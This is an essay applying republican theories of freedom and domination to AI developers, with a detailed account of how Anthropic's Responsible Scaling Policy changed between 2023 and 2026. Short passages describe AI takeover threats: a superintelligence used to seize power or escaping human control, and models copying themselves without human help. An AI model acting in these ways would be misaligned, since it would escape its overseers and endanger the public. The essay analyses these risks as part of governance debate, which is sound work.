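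Critics answer that "ignorable" just means "unlikely enough", which would bring republicans back to Carter's position. They also describe a husband who could stop his wife from leaving the house. Everyone knows that she is terminally ill and deeply depressed and has no wish to go out. News of his good intentions therefore wouldn't affect anyone's behaviour, but he still has complete power over her.

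Ingham and Lovett's question is still useful for thinking about AI developers. If people learned for certain that a company would never weaken its safety promises, legislators might drop a bill and worried employees might stop looking for other jobs. These reactions would suggest that the company's power to change its mind is not ignorable.

Simpson's hardest cases concern groups that haven't formed yet, so they apply less to a developer, which is already an organised agent whose board can decide what to do in new situations. His conclusion is more relevant to developers. He thinks we should give up the idea that only external checks can protect freedom, because at some point everyone has to rely on other people's civic virtue. On that view, a developer with a truly conscientious board might be no threat to anyone's freedom. But Simpson argues that institutions can't remove every danger from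 groups, which is no reason to rely on a board's virtue where an outside check is available.

### How distant a threat counts?

The philosopher Gerald Gaus gives the example of a former Soviet general in Ukraine who, in the 1990s, secretly maintains a battery of nuclear missiles as a hobby and never uses them. Gaus accepted that such a man would have made him less secure than he thought. But he found it absurd to say that the general had also made him less free, or that Gaus's freedom had increased when the general gave up the missiles.

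Alexander Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, uses this case to ask how far republican protection has to reach. Philosophers often discuss the question in terms of possible worlds, or ways things could have gone. Republicans think you are free only if you are safe from interference both in the actual world and in worlds where other people want different things from you. If every possible world counts, including worlds where your neighbour has superpowers, nobody is free, but if only the likely ones count, the republican view starts to look like Carter's.

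Pettit distinguishes between power that someone has now and power that someone might acquire. This distinction resolves the case of the superpowers but not the case of the general, because he already has his missiles.

Lovett and Christopher McCammon would exclude the general for a different reason. They hold that domination arises only within social relationships, where people take one another's likely reactions into account, and nobody does this with a general they have never heard of. Bryan rejects this because people can depend on someone without knowing it. He accepts the conclusion Gaus found absurd, that the general makes people less free.

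Bryan limits which threats count, leaving out natural accidents, interference too minor to affect someone's standing as a citizen, and worlds in which human psychology or the laws of nature are very different. A company's unused power to drop a promise would mostly still count. A new chief executive, a shortage of cash or a rival's product launch could easily change a board's mind without any change in human nature. An accident with an AI model is harder to classify than a natural accident because people built the model.

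Bryan's main proposal is to use distant threats as a "litmus test" of institutions rather than as a direct measure of how free each person is. If a retired general can keep nuclear missiles, inspectors have lost track of weapons and governments have failed to enforce the law. Countries with good missile defences may be less exposed to him. Asking what he could do shows officials where protection is missing, so they can try to provide it.

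Bryan gives a similar answer to Paul Sagar, who points out that OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, could raise prices sharply whenever it chose. Sagar finds it implausible that this makes everyone in the world unfree. Bryan says republicans should accept that it does, and he thinks Google and other multinational companies are in a comparable position. He would respond with stronger international rules, but he admits that these would leave voters in each country with fewer decisions to make. Republicans would give up some popular control of the state for protection from powers outside it.

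Gaus could reply that we should lock up nuclear missiles because they are dangerous, and that mentioning freedom adds nothing. This seems right about the missiles. Bryan's approach is more helpful when the person with the power is trustworthy, because it gives us a reason to examine the arrangements that gave him the power even if we expect no harm from him.

### Is the complaint really about inferiority?

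In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny agrees with republicans that a slave has a serious complaint against even a kind master. But he thinks the complaint is that the slave ranks below another person, which he calls subordination. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* is largely a reply to him.

As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, one person can be above another in several ways. She may have power over him, more power over other people than he has, or more respect than she has earned. The people involved must also act on that difference or have feelings about it. She might use her power or welcome having it, or he might submit by fearing it. He also submits if he feels grateful to her for not using it, as a slave with a kindly master well might.

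Kolodny thinks a difference in power may be harmless if it is brief, limited to one part of life or easy to escape, or if the people involved are equals in some deeper sense. He also thinks that only individual human beings can rank above or below one another, so calling a person inferior to a corporation would be a category mistake.

Kolodny says that republicans worry about mere possibilities, while he is concerned with how people actually treat one another. Pettit replies that having power over someone is a fact about the actual world. A master who never uses his whip still has a legal right to use it. Kolodny himself says that power includes what I can do to you as well as what I do. Pettit seems right about this, but it doesn't show that unused power reduces freedom.

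Kolodny also claims that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" have always referred to inferior rank. Pettit says they refer primarily to power, and that lower rank tends to follow once everyone knows who has power. He is willing to accept that complaints about rank and complaints about power are both valid. Slavery and caste are wrong for many reasons, so the same examples can support more than one theory.

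Pettit's most important argument is about what would solve the problem. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the day give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Suppose, unlike in the play, that Torvald has only goodwill towards her and regrets having this power. Pettit argues that if he doesn't exercise or endorse it, he no longer subordinates her, and Kolodny's complaint is resolved without any change in the law. For a republican, however, he still dominates her. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune whether or not she knows she has them.

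Nora could apparently end her subordination too, by refusing to be afraid or grateful. Pettit finds this troubling because it would make her partly to blame if she stayed submissive. Republicans don't have to blame the victim of domination, and sometimes they don't have to blame anybody, since the remedy is to change the law.

This may be a little unfair to Kolodny, who wants the law to protect spouses and employees and knows that states have enormous power. He thinks officials can avoid being citizens' superiors if, among other things, they serve impersonal reasons, answer to the public and give everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions. But Pettit asks whether someone must force officials to meet these conditions or they can simply choose to. If choosing is enough, citizens depend on their officials' goodwill, much as Nora depends on Torvald's. Kolodny could avoid this by requiring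 constitutional safeguards, though that would bring his position closer to the republican one.

Kolodny's account works rather well for most kindly masters. They enjoy their position and expect some gratitude, so they subordinate their slaves even if they never interfere. Kolodny and the republicans disagree mainly about the rare master who hates having power and whose slave neither fears nor thanks him.

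Kolodny's account is harder to apply to an AI company, because on his view a corporation can't be anyone's superior. He says something similar about the state, but adds that the state is really "other people" in "robes and badges", so citizens may still have a complaint against the individuals who make its decisions. The equivalent complaint about a developer would be against its directors and executives. But Kolodny thinks subordination requires a genuine relationship, and these individuals have no dealings with most of the people exposed to the risks. Employees who have to please those executives would have a clearer case.

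### A pledge that a developer keeps but could withdraw

A hypothetical developer promised five years ago to hold back dangerous models. It has kept the promise but could withdraw it tomorrow without anyone's consent. The table shows what each of these philosophers could say about the public's position. It assumes that exposing people to these models' risks counts as interfering with them, which is disputable.

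| Philosopher | Complaint while the developer keeps its pledge | What would resolve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pettit | The public is in the developer's power, however unlikely a withdrawal is | Outside checks that people share in controlling |
| Carter and Kramer | People lose some freedom, depending on how likely withdrawal and harm are | Anything that makes them less likely, including a more reliable board |
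| Simpson | Perhaps none, if the board's own restraint is strong enough | Civic virtue, along with whatever protection institutions can give |
| Bryan | The developer's power reduces freedom and points to a gap in public protection | New rules or institutions to close the gap |
| Kolodny | None against the company, but perhaps one against the people who run it | Leaders who answer to others and don't act as their superiors |

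Pettit and Carter would disagree most sharply if the developer replaced a reckless board with a conscientious one and changed nothing else. Carter and Kramer could hold that this restored most of the freedom people had lost, while Pettit would hold that the public still had a master, though a kinder one. All three could welcome giving an outside body the power to block the developer from withdrawing a commitment, but Carter and Kramer would do so only because it made withdrawal less likely.

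Even if the republican complaint fails, someone who thinks the kindly master's slave loses freedom only through the risk of interference can still object that a revocable pledge may not last. Kramer's account of freedom may cover more of the dangers from AI than Pettit's, because Kramer counts constraints that people cause by accident as well as those they intend.

Kolodny's complaint could also apply even if the pledge were certain to last, because a few executives might still have far more say than anyone else over the risks that everyone faces. To address it, they would have to share the decision or at least be accountable to others for how they made it.

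## Do AI developers have a master's power over the public?

The benevolent master could whip his slave whenever he chose. An AI developer can't start a pandemic just by choosing to, and presumably no developer wants one, but it can release a model that makes a pandemic more likely. Whether this gives the developer a master's power depends on what counts as interference. If raising the risk counts, the developer may have that power now, even while it keeps all its safety promises. If only the pandemic itself counts, it has nothing much like that power.

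### Does exposing people to a risk interfere with them?

In 2018, people in Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his parents complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of the test. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) argues that their complaint was about domination and would stand even if the cars never hurt anyone.

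They define imposing a risk as creating or raising the chance that something bad will happen to someone else. On their account, the company replaced the family's option of walking safely around the neighbourhood with a riskier one. It could do this more or less at will, because driverless-car companies had moved their tests out of California to avoid stricter safety rules, and Arizona did not require them to consult the residents.

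One can accept this without holding that a risk is itself a harm. In an earlier paper, Maheshwari (2021) argued that a risk that never materializes harms people only through its effects, such as distress. Suppose a man points a revolver loaded with one bullet at a sleeping friend and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the friend never finds out. The friend may not have been harmed, but for a moment his life depended on what the man felt like doing.

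Pettit's definition of interference seems to cover such cases. In his latest paper, he counts it as interference to make choosing an option more likely to have a bad consequence. He also seriously objects only to power over people's basic liberties, such as meeting others or moving house, and a severe pandemic would threaten most of these at once.

Pettit thinks that people interfere only when they know what they are doing, while Maheshwari and Nyholm also count negligence as interference. A developer that releases a model despite a warning from its own safety team meets both standards, because it knows about the risk even if it does not know whether an attack will follow. Releasing a model with a danger that nobody at the company foresaw would meet only Maheshwari and Nyholm's standard.

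Pettit says that someone must know about their power over others to dominate them. Oddly, this would seem to mean that a developer that never checks whether its model can help make a pathogen dominates people less than a rival that checks carefully. Pettit could reply that the careless developer still knows it can release an untested model, and that doing so is risky in itself.

The harder problem for this approach is that almost everything people do imposes some risk on others. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and people playing frisbee in a park might hit someone. Many philosophers believe in a right not to be put at risk, but Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that attempts to spell it out run into "a series of notorious puzzles". Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that frisbee players may dominate passers-by a little, but the benefits of letting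 people play outweigh this.

Developers could say the same about AI, and they can point to more impressive benefits than frisbee players can. A better distinction is that drivers accept roughly the same risks they impose, under rules that no single driver wrote. A developer's executives share some of the danger, since they could also die in a pandemic. But the public can't impose a comparable risk on them, and the company writes many of the rules itself.

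### Can a company be a master?

Domination requires a will, and it is not obvious that a company has one, even though the law can treat it as a person. Lovett and Pettit rely on *Group Agency*, a 2011 book by Christian List and Pettit. A group is an agent if it has organised itself to form fairly reliable judgments, keep to fairly coherent purposes, and coordinate its members to act on them. Corporations usually do this through a hierarchy that can promote or fire people. An AI developer easily meets these conditions if its staff test a model, its executives decide whether to release it, and its engineers carry out the decision.

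Some founders of these companies have worried about this power in rather republican terms. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, emailed a third, Elon Musk, to warn him against any arrangement in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". They objected to what the structure would let Musk do, whatever he intended.

The political economist Andy Hall quotes this email in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). He compares today's developers to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who wrote philosophy and favoured religious tolerance, but whose successors were free to ignore his values. Hall's main example is the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its AI model, Claude. He finds it thoughtful, but points out that Anthropic also interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it. The constitution covers how Claude should behave rather than when Anthropic should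 hold a model back, but the objection applies equally to both. Hall says he probably thinks a catastrophe is less likely than most of the people who wrote the constitution do, so one doesn't have to be especially frightened of AI to share his concern.

Stanger (2026) writes in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship." In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model to the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners instead. Stanger allows that this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that one private firm made it alone, without public deliberation or accountability to anyone. This case is about as close to a benevolent master as the AI industry has come, because the firm used its discretion cautiously and Stanger objects to the discretion itself.

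### Who can leave?

Someone who can easily leave a relationship is less dependent on the other party. Maheshwari and Nyholm give the example of a swimmer whose coach pushes her into taking some risks in training. If she can easily switch to another coach, the first one probably doesn't dominate her. People who depend on an AI developer vary a good deal in how easily they could leave and in what leaving would achieve.

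Users can switch to a rival's product, but Stanger points out that they can't take with them the months of conversations and corrections that made the old one useful. Stanger proposes a right to move this history between providers, much as people can keep their phone numbers when they change carriers. That would make it easier to leave a company, but people who left would be just as exposed to a pathogen designed with its model.

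Employees depend on a developer more heavily than the public does. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that employers govern their workers, sometimes even outside working hours, without having to answer to them. Maheshwari and Nyholm cite the book for the view that workplaces are often dominating. Anderson's argument applies fairly directly to AI companies, where, according to Hall, an employee who thinks a release is unsafe can object internally but management has the final say. But her argument is about people who take orders from a boss, and developers don't give the general public orders. An engineer who resigns no longer has to take those orders but still faces the same risks as everyone else.

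Citizens of the developer's own country can't escape those risks either, but they can vote for people who might regulate the company. Foreigners usually can't, and have to hope that their own governments have influence over it. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that technology companies operate across too many borders, and change their products too quickly, for national governments to hold them to account. His cases come from advertising and social media. In one, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to use a private browser so that targeted adverts don't give away the surprise. In another, company executives can influence elections in countries where they don't live.

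*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) objects that private firms set the norms for what people can say, see and use, outside the institutions that the public recognises as having authority. Both papers are about companies that shape what people think and do, not about catastrophes. Hamilton's point about borders also applies to catastrophes, though, and may even be stronger there. A country could ban a social network, but banning a foreign AI model would not keep out a disease that someone abroad had used the model to design.

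### Would a rival build it anyway?

A master can spare his slave by choosing not to whip him, but a developer that holds back a dangerous model may not protect anyone, because a competitor might release an equally dangerous one a month later. If the public faces the same risk whatever this developer does, it is hard to see how the developer has a master's power over them.

The company may also have little choice. If it waits, it could lose customers, investors and its best researchers, and its views on safety would then matter very little. Anthropic has used a version of this argument about its own commitments. On this view, the race is dangerous but no company in it is a master, because Pettit's master interferes at will, whereas these companies act under pressure from one another.

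Some good evidence supports the objection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing encourages both companies and governments to cut corners on safety, and that everyone could lose, including the winner's citizens. But it also says that China does not yet seem bent on racing to build AI far more capable than people, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. If this is right, the claim that "they would build it anyway" could become true partly because Americans acted on it.

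The objection also assumes that rivals would fully replace whatever a cautious developer gave up. For illustration, suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one developer stops and nobody takes over its work, the chance falls to about 3.9%. If a rival takes over the work and its risk, the chance stays at 4.9% and the developer's sacrifice achieves nothing.

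If one of the five becomes reckless and its own chance rises to 10%, the total jumps to about 13.5%, and the others can do little to lower it. Competitors can cancel out a developer's caution much more easily than its recklessness, and the power to make things worse is the one that matters to republicans.

The same point applies to a slave with several owners. In Simpson's example, a slave has three masters, none of whom could overpower him alone. If each of them could, the slave would still have a master, even though any one of the three could truthfully say that his own kindness won't keep the slave safe because the other two might whip him anyway.

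The analogy with a master still applies to companies under competitive pressure. A slave owner with large debts may feel he has to work his slaves harder, but he still owns them. Republican theorists want checks that protect the weaker party, and this kind of competition works against that protection. The car companies in Arizona were also rushing to beat their rivals.

Republican theory has trouble accounting for risks that only several companies together could remove. Hall reports that Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, said he would rethink the pace of development if he knew that his peers felt the same. If enough of them did, they could slow down together. But if Lovett and Pettit are right that a group can't dominate anyone before it has formed, each company has power over the risk it adds, and nobody has power over the rest. The public's exposure to that remaining risk may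 therefore be terrible without counting as domination.

Some theorists would say that the structure of competition dominates people. Lovett and Pettit accept this only "in a derived sense", meaning that a structure can help particular agents to dominate others. For example, Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped to sustain slavery, and employers who refused to hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands. Investors and governments that reward AI companies for speed could similarly be helping developers to dominate the public. Pettit adds that people can sometimes complain to the state simply because it is able to fix the problem. So the public could have a legitimate complaint even though a developer might have a decent excuse.

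Pettit is fairly tolerant of markets because he regards the shoppers who push up a price as a "mere multitude" with no will of its own. His critics on the left answer that a worker who is free to leave any one employer may still have to work for some employer. Even Pettit's more tolerant view gives frontier AI developers little defense, because their market consists of a few large companies that make deliberate decisions about risks they have described in public. The competition objection would be stronger if thousands of small firms could build frontier models.

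Competition may also help solve this problem. Hall suggests that Anthropic could promise to let outsiders review and halt its models if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. The companies could then stop citing one another as a reason not to act.

### What if developers build superintelligence?

Some writers think superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more capable than people at nearly everything, will soon give developers far more power than any slave owner had. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum post, imagines that a US military research agency builds it first and that the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sent in the army, the AI would defeat it. Whoever controlled this system might not need anyone's help, unlike a slave owner, who relied on courts and neighbours to help him keep his slaves.

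*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, even about superintelligence that nobody controls. In its simple model, rival systems would treat people better than a single system would, because people could flee from one to another. Even a single system would have a selfish reason to keep humans productive. This would not reassure a republican much, since the system would still be like a master who looks after his slaves because they are useful.

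The seriousness of this concern depends on forecasts that experts dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many now expect this within a decade. They also cite sceptics who think inventions will still have to pass slowly through procurement and production, and others who expect espionage to wipe out any country's lead. On Pettit's view, power that a developer might acquire later isn't domination today, however worrying it is.

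Superintelligence could also leave the developer with no power at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligent system before solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, would be irreversible. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's test to such a system and concludes that its abilities alone would give it uncontrolled power. Legislators can control a central bank because they can monitor it and change its mandate. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence would not help people who couldn't use it, and the usual republican remedy of redesigning the institution would fail because the system's power would come from its abilities. The developer's staff would then be in the same position as everyone else, even though the developer would have chosen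 to switch the system on.

### How much of the analogy holds?

The comparison between a developer and a master holds even without superintelligence, provided that exposing people to a serious risk counts as interfering with them. A developer is the kind of agent that can be a master, it can make the public less safe by its own decision, and people can't avoid the danger by refusing to use its products. Many employees are better off in this last respect, since they can at least quit.

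In most other ways the developer's power is weaker than the master's. A master controlled nearly every part of a slave's life and could single him out for punishment, while a developer has power over one kind of danger and has no particular person in mind. That danger would usually reach people through accidents or criminals. Few people feel any need to flatter a developer. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat such flattery as a typical mark of domination, though they also count the tyre-slashing in Chandler as a burdensome step that people took because they had no better way to object.

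A developer's power over the public also depends on how dangerous its models are. A developer has little of this power if its models add little to what a determined criminal could find elsewhere. But if a model could help a novice start a pandemic, millions of people depend on a release decision in which they have no say, and it matters a great deal whether the company can change its rules for withholding a model.

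## How did Anthropic change its promise to pause?

Anthropic has revised its rules for withholding a model eight times since September 2023. Most of the revisions were small, but the one that took effect on 24 February 2026 ended the company's promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic could make this change without outside approval.

The rules are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. The company keeps the old versions online with notes on what changed, so anyone can compare the promise across versions.

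### The if-then design of 2023

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments, in which Anthropic promised to adopt stated safeguards, or to pause, if a model reached a stated capability. Anthropic (2023) modelled it on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories, which require far more precautions for Ebola than for baker's yeast. Anthropic called its levels AI Safety Levels and required higher ones for more dangerous models.

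Level 1 was for models that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Models at this level might give information about bioweapons that a search engine wouldn't, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

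Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic promised to make its security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model and even a foreign government would find the theft expensive. Before releasing the model, the company would ask world-class experts to try to get dangerous help from it, and would release it only if the experts failed. Anthropic hadn't decided what level 4 should involve, but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

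Anthropic would test for warning signs of the next level every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved.) Anthropic designed the tests to detect these signs at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should detect warning signs at 100. A model that passed at 99 would be tested again by 396, still well short of 600.

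Anthropic promised to pause training if a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic could move a model to a lower level if, for example, defences against biological attacks improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count information that came from other companies' models, because that could start a race to the bottom. If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

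Anthropic could relax these commitments in two ways. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, it could imagine loosening the rules substantially. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its case to the public as far as possible. Anthropic could also make an ordinary amendment, which needed only the approval of its board after the board had consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The emergency procedure was therefore stricter than the ordinary one. Anthropic said it expected most ordinary amendments to be incremental, but the text did not require this.

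### Three smaller revisions

The promise remained in the next three revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) open with the same sentence. Anthropic did change how it would decide whether the promise applied and what counted as a safeguard.

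In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the sixfold margin because, it said, nobody could yet measure such margins with confidence. It stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was still far enough from a dangerous capability. A model's ability to copy itself became a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing, whereas before it would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic tightened the policy in one respect by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

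At the same time, Anthropic admitted some lapses in the policy's first year. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It responded to the delay by allowing itself more time. Rushing may well make tests worse, but the company had decided for itself that it had broken a rule, that the breach was harmless and that the rule should be looser.

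In March 2025 Anthropic gave up the promise to define each level before training models at the level below. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities don't appear in clear groups, so it would be simpler to review the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a footnote about theft by insiders, such as employees with access to the company's systems. The level 3 security standard had never covered highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It reasoned that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to trick a model into answering than to steal it, and that few employees could steal one. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it began applying the level 3 safeguards to some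 of its models. The explanation is plausible and the change was small, but outsiders who disagreed had no way to delay it.

### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) openly departs from the company's earlier policy, which it describes as a commitment to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

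How much this matters depends on how far Anthropic's plans for itself differ from its recommendations for developers in general. One threshold covers AI that could significantly help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that these teams would not become significantly more likely to succeed. It thinks this would probably require something like level 4 on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. But for its own models, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing level 3 ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to these threats.

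The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is wider for AI that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers show that their models wouldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe, including the world's strongest governments and the developer's own chief executive. Its own plans are ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of whether its models have bad goals, and regular public reports. These may all be useful, but a company could do all of them and still be unable to make the argument Anthropic recommends. Anthropic says that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

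Some firm commitments remain. Anthropic says it will keep its level 3 protections or replace them with something at least as strong. These protections are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from making known chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic moved much of its other safety work into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated targets. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments and promises to grade its own progress in public. It also says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it can't reach it. The early results are fairly good. By April 2026, the company had launched the security research projects it had listed. In October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a goal almost three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. A company can keep a nonbinding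 promise, but neither of these goals required Anthropic to hold back a model.

The most useful addition is probably the risk report, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

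An outside expert must review a risk report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete copy of the report and can publish criticism of it, but can't stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

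If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. In 2023, Anthropic refused to accept this kind of argument at all.

### When Anthropic still has to wait

Version 3.0 kept some duties to delay. An appendix contains competitor clauses, which make Anthropic's obligations depend on what other developers are doing. The clauses apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI research threshold.

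If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If rivals have such models or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument, it must match their safety or delay until it can. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a rival has adopted and Anthropic could adopt as cheaply, but it doesn't promise to delay while doing so.

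No clause requires Anthropic to delay when a rival is close behind and careless. In the earlier worked example, a pause in this situation costs $2 billion because several competitors are near. Anthropic might still pause, but that would depend on what its leaders wanted.

The duty to delay while in the lead is also conditional. It lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and delaying shrinks that lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to make a model safe. If it waits and its rivals don't, they will catch up after six months, and Anthropic may then go ahead with safeguards that are still three months from ready. The condition also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, and Anthropic warns that it will often have too little information to be sure which situation it is in.

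Anthropic made these changes to prepare for a situation in which it paused while others kept going, which it said "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to plan for. It therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had become ruinous. Its defenders can reasonably say that withdrawing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. The drawback is that nobody will now find out whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise when doing so seriously harmed the company.

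### From a duty to a liberty

Version 3.1 followed on 2 April 2026. In response to readers' requests for clarification, Anthropic added that it would "remain free" to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even when the policy didn't require it. The company said this had also been true of version 3.0.

Anthropic was also free to pause in 2023, as every AI developer is, since nobody can make a company train a model. By 2026, in many situations, it still had this freedom but no longer promised to use it. In the earlier example, Maya promised Tom a lift to the hospital. If she now tells him only that she is still free to drive him on Friday, that is true, but she no longer owes him the lift. He should probably book a taxi, and he can't complain if she stays at home.

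Similarly, Anthropic used to have a duty to pause when its safeguards weren't ready, and now it usually has only a liberty to do so. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the competitor clauses don't cover, which sounds sincere but doesn't commit it to any specific action.

No outsider could have enforced the old duty under the policy either, but an employee or a journalist could have quoted it to an executive who wanted to train a model without the required safeguards. The executive would have had to deny that the safeguards were missing, admit to breaking the rule, or ask the board to change it in public. Under the current text, the executive can usually reply that the company considered pausing and decided against it.

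### Three more versions by July

Version 3.2, from 29 April 2026, gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic also now needs the trust's approval when choosing reviewers, where previously it only had to consult the trust. This is a real but modest transfer of power away from the company's managers.

On 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in version 3.3 of the policy. Under the February text, a model crossed the threshold by significantly helping a team to make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Under the May text, the weapon need only threaten harm comparable to Covid-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must be able to substitute for one of the world's few hundred or so leading specialists, which seems to make it harder to reach. Anthropic says the new wording better matches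 the threat it is worried about. It is hard to say whether the revision tightened or loosened the policy overall.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic had promised to show complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promised to show them to at least 200 employees and give the others a version with minimal cuts. It said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It also agreed to disclose, at least in general terms, any cuts to the public version.

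The July version also redefined the AI research threshold, which by then was the most important one. A company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. If models normally become 9 times more powerful in a year, as measured by effective compute, they would become 81 times (9 × 9) more powerful at the doubled rate. Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

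### The case for the change and the case against

Anthropic's main argument is the familiar one that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to careless competitors and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic knew about competition in 2023 and refused to accept it as an excuse. That refusal may have been a mistake, but a reader of the 2023 policy had no reason to expect Anthropic to abandon the principle in under three years.

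In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that governments had in the meantime been slow to act on AI safety, and that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. It also says that one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards the old policy envisaged for later levels. It cites RAND's conclusion that the highest level of security on RAND's scale was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

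The thresholds had also turned out to be much vaguer than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the models are safe, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. These problems are a good reason to redraw the thresholds or let somebody else judge them, but a weaker reason to drop the duty that applied once a model had crossed one.

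*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports another argument for the new version, whose development Holden Karnofsky led. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. This gave the company a reason not to declare it, so the public might get a misleading picture of the risk.

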